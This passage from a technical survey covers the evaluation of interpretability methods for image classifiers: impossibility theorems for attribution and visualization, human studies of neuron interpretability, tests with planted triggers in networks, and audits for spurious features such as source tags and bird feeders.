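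The theory also suggests that neurons with simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 neurons of Inception-V1. For each neuron, they took the 20 photographs that activated it most and optimized them to activate it further. They measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next, since a linear function's gradient never turns. Neurons whose gradients turned less at the start of the optimization were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). The correlation was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was uncorrelated with the human results (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

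Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploration, such as forming a hypothesis about a neuron, but not for confirming one. They also advise combining it with photographs from the dataset and other methods. For example, a researcher who sees stripes in an optimized image can then edit the stripes in photographs and measure the result. Because a network's owner can alter its visualizations without altering its behaviour on photographs, they do not consider feature visualization a reliable tool for outside auditors such as regulators.

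### What complete attributions can't reveal

Bilodeau and Kim, two of the researchers behind these theorems, had already worked on a similar result for attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the image's score minus the baseline's. It is linear if, whenever a model is the sum of two others, its attributions for that model are the sums of its attributions for the two. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

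For example, suppose stripes are the only feature, and an image has 2 units of them while the baseline has none. One classifier's score is half the amount of stripes, so it rises from 0 to 1. Another classifier's score also starts at 0, but it rises to 2 at 1 unit of stripes and then falls to 1 at 2 units. Because of completeness, any such method must give the stripes an attribution of 1 in both cases, even though adding another half unit of stripes would raise the first classifier's score to 1.25 and lower the second's to 0.5.

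Suppose someone has to decide from the attribution alone whether more stripes would raise the score, and answers "yes" with probability h when the attribution is 1. At that attribution, they are right with probability h if more stripes would raise the score and 1 − h if more stripes would lower it. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

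Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for images with many features, covering every complete and linear method and every rule for drawing a conclusion from its attributions. The set of possible models must include models that behave alike away from the image but differently near it, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. The example also depends on the baseline lying outside the region in question. If the baseline had 1.9 units of stripes instead of none, the attribution would be 0.05 for the rising score and −0.1 for the falling one, so its sign would correctly show whether the score rises or falls.

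The theorem therefore rules out guaranteed conclusions about how the score responds to small changes in the image, and people often want such conclusions from a heatmap. Someone looking for a spurious feature, for instance, wants to know whether the score would change without it. Even a feature with an attribution of zero can affect the score. If the score is 0 with no grass, rises to 2 at 1 unit of grass and returns to 0 at 2 units, the grass in an image with 2 units gets an attribution of 0, although removing half of it would raise the score by 2.

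All of these attributions correctly account for how the image's score differs from the baseline's, but a comparison between two distant images can't reliably predict what happens close to one of them. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. In the first example, the gradient gives the right answer for both classifiers (0.5 and −1), but it is reliable only for changes small enough that the slope stays about the same.

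Prior knowledge helps with attribution as it does with visualization. Haufe and colleagues note that for a linear model, the gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the model's weights. Those weights and the constant determine every image's score. For deep networks, the theorem is again a worst-case result, showing only that such methods can fail to beat random guessing. But Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained image networks, where conclusions drawn from such attributions were often close to chance.

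*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on ranking features across several models. Suppose stripes and grass almost always occur together, so that the stripe classifier and the grass classifier above are about equally accurate. A faithful ranking puts stripes first for one and grass first for the other, while a stable ranking is the same for both. In this case, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that no two features are tied. To understand one trained network, it is natural to give up stability across networks, but anyone who wants to know which feature matters for recognizing zebras in general has to accept ties between features that the data can't separate.

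*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the heatmap. These assumptions include the baseline, the path from the baseline to the image, and how the method replaces hidden pixels. The theorem still applies when researchers report them, but readers can then tell which comparison produced the numbers.

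### Running the classifier again

As a solution, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. In the stripes example, computing the score at 2.5 units shows whether adding half a unit raises it. This takes one extra run of the classifier and no attribution.

For questions about many photographs, repeated runs also come with a guarantee that holds for every classifier, including those that defeat the other methods. Suppose someone adds flowers to 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and counts how often the predicted class changes to "bee". By a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, the share in such a sample lies within

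√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.043

of the share among all photographs of that kind at least 95% of the time. The formula contains nothing about the network, so it makes no difference how large or irregular the network is. But the guarantee covers only this edit and this kind of photograph, and somebody first has to suspect the flowers.

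## Experiments on what people learn from the explanations

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether it makes sense to them. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at pictures of a network's features and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each one was interpretable. But a person can find a picture clear and still be wrong about what the feature responds to. Other researchers therefore ask people questions with known answers, such as which of two photographs activates a neuron more, and count the correct answers.

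### Choosing between two photographs

The standard task comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it very little. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from the top of the neuron's activation range and one from the bottom, and picks the one that activates the neuron more. Guessing is right 50% of the time.

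The neurons were channels of GoogLeNet, and the reference images were either photographs or images optimized with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimized images, and they were close to chance with no reference images. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with optimized images, and experience with such networks made no significant difference. When people saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for optimized images.

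The comparison favours photographs because the two test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how neurons respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but with photographs as test images, participants can do well without distinguishing the feature a neuron responds to from features that often appear with it. Helping people make that distinction is the main argument for optimized images. If a neuron responds to stripes and all its top photographs show zebras on grass, a participant who thinks it responds to grass will usually still pick the right photograph.

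### Covering part of the photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can identify what in an image causes a neuron to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square was placed to leave the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other. Participants then had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who mistakes a stripe neuron for a grass neuron will tend to pick the wrong one.

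Five groups of 50 people did this task, each group with different reference images or none. People who saw optimized images were right 67% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 68%), and people who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time. The groups that saw photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except in the most important patch were right 66% to 67% of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Simple rules that ignore the neuron, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible, reached 63%.

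Optimized images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The test is too coarse to be conclusive, since the square covers about a sixth of GoogLeNet's input. A square over a dog's eyes also hides much of its face, so the task can't test whether people have learned that a neuron responds to eyes rather than whole faces. The later studies of MACO and VITAL also used partly covered photographs, so they have a similar limitation.

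### Nine networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reused the first task to test whether larger networks or more training data make neurons easier to understand. The study covered 767 neurons, about 85 from each of nine networks, and had more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

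With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any other network than on GoogLeNet, the oldest, and slightly worse on the newest designs. Photographs helped more than optimized images for every network on which the researchers compared the two. The researchers left vision transformers out of this comparison, for which there was no generally accepted way to make optimized images. Adversarial training made the optimized images of a ResNet-50 more useful, but photographs were still much more useful.

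An accuracy of 80% overstates how well people understand the neurons, because the test photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activations. A photograph at that percentile still activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with optimized images it fell almost to chance.

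The researchers considered whether neurons might respond to something different at these lower activations, which would make the harder test unfair. They argued against this because the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. But a neuron with two triggers can also have a single peak. The neuron in the earlier example, which responds slightly more to cats than to cars, has one peak, yet its top images rarely show cars. Some of the drop may therefore come from polysemantic neurons. Either way, the drop is consistent with the theorems about feature visualization, which show that a function's extremes don't determine its other values.

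### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons this way would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two test photographs. If S(q, E) is the average similarity of a photograph to a set, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

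p = σ([S(q⁺, E⁺) − S(q⁺, E⁻) − S(q⁻, E⁺) + S(q⁻, E⁻)] / 0.16)

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.4 to the others, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The sum in brackets is 0.3 and p is 0.87. The average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs is the neuron's Machine Interpretability Score. The paper writes 0.16 as a multiplier, but then no score could exceed 0.66, and it reports averages of 0.99 for some groups of neurons, so the constant is presumably a divisor.

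The score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy across the neurons from 2023. Because each neuron had only about 30 human answers, even a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to pick untested neurons that should be especially easy or hard in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 people, accuracy was highest on neurons with high scores and lowest on those with low scores.

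They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower (correlation −0.54). When they trained a ResNet-50, its average score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

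DreamSim has no access to the neuron and only compares how images look. Its success suggests that people can also do well on the task by matching overall appearance. Even the neurons of an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many respond to colour. A high score therefore means that a neuron's top photographs look alike and differ from the bottom ones. People can achieve it without knowing which property activates the neuron.

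### Right answers without the informative images

Participants can also use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the test photographs. If one test photograph shows corn and so do several of the weakly activating images, the other photograph is probably the answer, whatever the neuron responds to. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants had already said that these images were important to their choices.

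To measure this effect, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each neuron's activation ranking (25,000th of 50,000). These contain little information about what the neuron responds to, so people should have been right about half the time. For the ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance.

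| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the largest possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the second row from the first and conclude that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable, which reverses the 2023 ranking. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. Dividing each difference by the points still available above the baseline, as in the last row, makes the two networks practically equal. The control is good evidence that raw accuracies aren't comparable between networks, but weak evidence that the transformer is easier to understand.

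Ruling out a photograph can also involve understanding the neuron. Hesse and colleagues found that the least activating images can reveal what suppresses a neuron, which is part of what it computes. The task can't show whether a participant has recognized this or only noticed some corn.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks in which participants had no wrong photograph to rule out. They used these tasks to test features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

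The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were supervised, meaning that they had learned from class labels. The other four were foundation models, large networks trained for use in many tasks, and were the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. For each network, the researchers trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and selected the three features that contributed most to its prediction for each of 559 images. This gave 500 to 1,300 different features per network.

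For every feature, participants saw an optimized image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and RISE heatmaps of where it is active in them. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score depends on p, the share of the photograph's pixels with a heatmap value no higher than at the click, and on m, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

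score = 0.5 p / m, if p < m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7, a click with p = 0.94 scores 0.9, and one with p = 0.35 scores 0.25. A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues describe this as the chance level, although random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.4 in this example. A more useful baseline would come from people who click without seeing an explanation, since many of them would click on the main object and often be right.

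In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with CLIP, between the description and crops from the nine photographs, each taken around the point where the feature is most active. Mismatched crops and descriptions average 0.19 on this measure. Agreement is the average similarity, measured with a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

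The analysis used about 13,400 answers from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table shows each network's median scores and average confidence. The clicking score is multiplied by 100.

| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
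| Agreement of descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicking, plausibility and agreement. ViT-B still had the best clicking score when the heatmaps came from a different attribution method, though ViT-S fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. When six other models replaced CLIP as the judge of plausibility, ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last. CLIP's own plausibility rank is less certain because CLIP was also the original judge. It ranked below both DINO models when BLIP, one of the alternatives, was the judge.

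People's confidence did not predict accuracy well. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, but the network came last on clicking and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). A study that measured only how well people said they understood the features would have ranked DINOv2 first.

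### What interpretable networks have in common

The best predictor of all three scores was how concentrated a feature's activation is within an image. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when every pixel in a heatmap has the same value and 1 when only one pixel is nonzero. Its correlations with the networks' scores were 0.91 for clicking, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. This makes sense, because people can point at and name a feature that is active only on a wheel. But the first two correlations are hard to interpret, because the researchers used RISE heatmaps to measure concentration, to score the clicks and to choose the crops for plausibility. The agreement score only compares the descriptions with each other, so its correlation of 0.82 is the most independent evidence.

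Networks also scored higher if they grouped images into broad categories as people do, for instance by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. On one of the two datasets used to test this, the correlations were about 0.85. Agreement with people on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict the scores.

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three tasks, and concluded that the two are largely unrelated. But with only six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, similar to the −0.54 obtained with the automated measure across 835 networks. A moderate tendency for more accurate networks to be less interpretable fits these results better than no relation does. DINOv3, whose training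 encourages features that are active in small regions, is one of the more capable networks and also did fairly well in the experiment, so the tendency has exceptions.

### Predicting the classifier's decision

A person can point to a feature or name it without knowing how it affects a class. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for the classifier's predictions, but they did not ask participants what the classifier would predict. To answer that, even someone who understood every feature would need to know how much weight each one has, and a class can depend on hundreds of them.

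A few studies have asked people to predict a classifier's decisions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had 1,150 people learn how a classifier chooses between two classes. In each of three sessions, participants first saw images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for new images without heatmaps, so they could not read the answer off the heatmap. They were scored on their predictions, not on whether they found the explanations convincing.

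One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, and another sorted leaves that non-experts can hardly tell apart. For the third classifier, the researchers chose ImageNet photographs, half of which it had misclassified, so recognizing the object did not help people predict the classifier's answer. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three sessions.

| Shown while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
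|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves, where a heatmap that highlights the snow almost reveals the rule. No method helped noticeably on the ImageNet photographs. This fits the earlier point that heatmaps show where the evidence is but seldom what it is. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would help people. Colin and colleagues found that a heatmap's complexity and the difficulty of identifying the highlighted feature were better predictors of failure.

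Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes, using Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and two other methods with nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four possible predictions for an image, each with its explanation but without the class name, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that this test hides the similarity values ProtoPNet uses and has people give overly fine ratings. Both choices could make prototypes seem less useful than they are, but neither explains why people found explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

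In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked people to estimate someone's age from a photograph with a network's help. Seeing the network's estimate made people more accurate. Adding a heatmap, even a random one, did not significantly change their accuracy or their trust in the network.

In all of these experiments, people could rely partly on what they already knew about the objects in the photographs. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by using artificial time series instead of images. They simulated the classifier, so they knew which stretch of each curve decided the class and could set how much of that stretch the highlighting covered. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 people predicted the classifier's decisions for 20 new curves, with the highlighting still visible.

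Participants predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was fully correct, but their accuracy fell no further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. A person can therefore pass a prediction test with a mistaken rule if it usually gives the same answers as the classifier on the test examples.

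## Tests with planted features and audits of trained classifiers

Nobody can check a rule that a person infers from an ordinary network, because nobody knows the right one. To create a known answer, researchers alter the training images so that a chosen feature, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, appears with one class. After training, they paste the tag onto other images and count how often the prediction switches to that class. If it usually does, the classifier relies on the tag, and a good interpretation method should reveal this.

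These tests imitate a fault called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see their faces.

### Triggers that people try to name

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers, four of each kind in the table, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trigger makes the network predict an unrelated class.

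| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Repainting with elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the scene | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods under easy conditions. They used each method to make a heatmap for an image that contained a patch trigger, then compared the heatmap with the patch's true position. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

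Auditors normally have no image that contains the trigger, so the main test used nine methods that construct or search for pictures of it. For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they picked correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Images optimized in Fourier space did not convincingly help people. Pictures of the ten inner neurons that contributed most to the class helped less than pictures of the class neuron itself, probably because the network spreads its response to the trigger over many neurons. Most of the best methods optimize a patch instead of a whole image. They paste the patch onto many photographs and adjust it until the network assigns the photographs to the target class, using an image generator to keep the patch recognizable. No method worked for the style triggers. People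 were most accurate when they saw the pictures from all nine methods together, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a follow-up competition in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Yun's team set a new record on the 12 triggers by improving the patch method. Another team, which optimized images for the class neuron, found that maximizing the class score tended to produce the class's natural features, which obscured the trigger, so an image optimized for "cicada" can simply show a cicada. Yun's team avoided this by penalizing patches that resembled the target class.

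The entrants also had to find four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one, which used SNAFUE, identified only the spoon. SNAFUE searches for natural pictures that work as patches, and it had been among the best methods in 2023.

One of the two complete answers came from TextCAVs, a variant of TCAV that needs only a concept's name and no pictures of it. CLIP turns the name into a vector, and a trained linear layer converts it into a direction in the network's activations. The method then measures how fast the class score rises along that direction, both in the network with the triggers and in an ordinary ImageNet network. Suppose that for the class "drum", the rate for "drumstick" is 1.5 in the network with the triggers and 1.4 in the ordinary one, while the rates for "carrot" are 0.9 and 0.1.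 The carrot is the likely trigger because its rate differs more between the networks, even though drumsticks matter more to the class.

Yun's team, who gave the other complete answer, also compared the network with one that had no triggers. This removes the natural features that hide a trigger, but an auditor of an ordinary classifier seldom has a clean network for comparison. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably have the same fault. The entrants also knew there were exactly four secret triggers, whereas an ordinary auditor would not know how many faults to look for.

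### Birds with removable parts

A planted trigger tests whether a method finds one strong feature, while *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests whether attribution methods rank several features correctly. Its dataset contains 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can redraw any bird without one of these parts, and the resulting drop in the class score measures that part's importance. Half of the training images had a random number of parts removed, so birds with missing parts are familiar input for the network.

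For each test image, the researchers ranked the five parts by their importance in a heatmap and by their measured importance, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. They rescaled the average correlations to run from 0 to 1. The table converts them back to the original scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
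|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The methods did better at the easier task of separating important parts from unimportant ones. When the program kept only the parts that integrated gradients marked as important, the three networks gave the same answer as before for 86% to 94% of the images. When it removed those parts, the answer changed for 85% to 92%.

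Some of the low correlations may come from how the test defines importance. If a network can recognize a species from either its tail or its wings, removing one hardly changes the network's score for that species, as with the two zebras in the occlusion example. A heatmap that credits both parts would be reasonable but do poorly on the test. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each part as if it acted alone. That assumption may also help explain why BagNet had the highest overall score of the 24 combinations of network and method. BagNet scores small patches separately and adds up the results, so each part's effect depends less on the others.

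ProtoPNet had a correlation of −0.52, so its explanations tended to rank the parts in the wrong order. The researchers also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to prototypes. Only 51% shared a bird part with the prototype, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird. Earlier examples had shown that such mismatches occur, and these figures suggest they can be common, at least on artificial birds.

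### Users who don't know what to look for

In these tests, people knew there was something to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examine the more realistic case, in which people do not know this, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the feature switched more than 85% of other images to the chosen class, and as sound if the figure stayed below 10% for every class and feature.

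The first question was whether heatmaps reveal the tag when it is in the image. The table gives the similarity (SSIM) between each heatmap and an ideal one that marks only the tag. A low value is correct for the sound network, which ignores the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
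| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag for the faulty networks, but they marked it nearly as clearly for the sound ones. On the dog photographs, the gradient marked it slightly more clearly for the network that didn't use it. A highlighted tag is therefore not enough to conclude that the network relies on it. The methods were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

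Heatmaps can't highlight the tag in images that don't contain it. A user could still notice that something looks odd, but the maps gave no clear sign of the fault. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers supplied them as concepts.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw TCAV results, and some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions.

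Participants who were not warned about spurious features gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty network, giving it a median of 2 and the sound network a median of 3. The warned participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps preferred the sound network, with a median of 4 versus 3, but did not reject the faulty one. Those who saw influential training images gave both networks a median of 3.

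*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the user doesn't know the spurious feature, and concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may be effective.

### How planted features differ from learned ones

Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so real faults may be much harder to find. The way they planted the natural objects shows why. For each object, they relabelled roughly 870 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. The class "cicada" originally had about 1,300 images, so around 40% of the images with that label now contained a fork and probably no cicada. The network can't fit those labels without using the fork. But a bird feeder usually appears with a hummingbird, so a network can ignore the feeder and still be right.

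A method that fails on planted triggers will probably do no better on similar features that a network has learned by itself. Success on the triggers is weaker evidence of how the method will perform on those features. The triggers also leave out some kinds of fault. All 12 are things added to an image, whereas in the 2026 experiment with stickers on skin photographs, the classifier learned to treat the absence of a planted feature as evidence. A test also needs a network without the fault for comparison, such as the classifier trained on balanced portraits in the evaluation of DEXTER's bias reports.

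### Horses with a source tag

Auditors of an ordinary classifier don't know in advance which features it uses, so they have to confirm each suspicion with an experiment. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes statistics of small image patches. Both recognized horses well.

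Heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation suggested that a Fisher-vector classifier was using a tag naming the photograph's source to recognize horse pictures. For some images, a neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained the tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Two edits confirmed the suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the network's, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

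The neural network in the study used padding at the edges of the photographs, not the tag, although people often tell this story as one about neural networks. The researchers had added the padding to make the photographs square, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. They looked through the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that it used the padding, and discovered this only by clustering the heatmaps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

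### A search through all of ImageNet

In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, meaning features that can make a classifier predict a class when its object is absent. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50 because images optimized on such a network show recognizable features.

The class score is a constant plus the sum of the neuron activations, each multiplied by its weight for the class. For each class, the method applies principal component analysis to these products to find the combinations that vary most among the training images. Suppose a class has two neurons whose products average (3, 2), and one image has (2, 5). Ignoring the constant, the image scores 7, compared with an average of 5. If the components have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the image differs from the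 average by 1.8 along the first and −2.6 along the second. One unit along the first direction adds 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 to the score, and one unit along the second adds 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The components therefore contribute 2.52 and −0.52, which add up to the difference of 2.

The program then optimized an image for each of the 128 components with the most variance, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten images that gave the highest probability for the class. A person looked at each of these images together with five training photographs and their Grad-CAM heatmaps. If they consistently showed something other than the class object, the person marked the component as spurious. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person then checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

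One feature was a bird feeder for the class "hummingbird", visible in about 15% of that class's training photographs. Others were graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and water jets for "fireboat".

Real photographs confirmed the suspicion that optimized images had helped raise. Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million images for ones that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Several ordinary networks made the same mistakes as the robust one. They labeled bird feeders as hummingbirds, even when bees were on the feeder and "bee" was an available class. The researchers picked photographs that the networks misclassified, so the results show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label "hummingbird", but not how often this happens.

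They also collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and compared them with test photographs of the real objects. They measured the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a random photograph of the object than to a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. It was 0.63 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.85 for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet. These values are lower than they would be for a random sample, because a photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four networks, including the robust one, misclassified it. The vision transformer reached 0.92 when it was pretrained on a larger dataset in which some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, have their own classes.

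The components can also be used for a simple repair, which subtracts a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive. In the example above, this would lower the score from 7 to 4.48. For the robust network, the repair raised the measure from 0.63 to 0.76 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. For the vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, the measure rose only from 0.850 to 0.859.

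### Hospitals and follicles

Medical classifiers often learn to recognize where an image came from. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that worked poorly across hospitals because it had learned to identify the source hospital of its training images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital can reveal such a fault without any interpretation method, but only after someone tests the classifier there.

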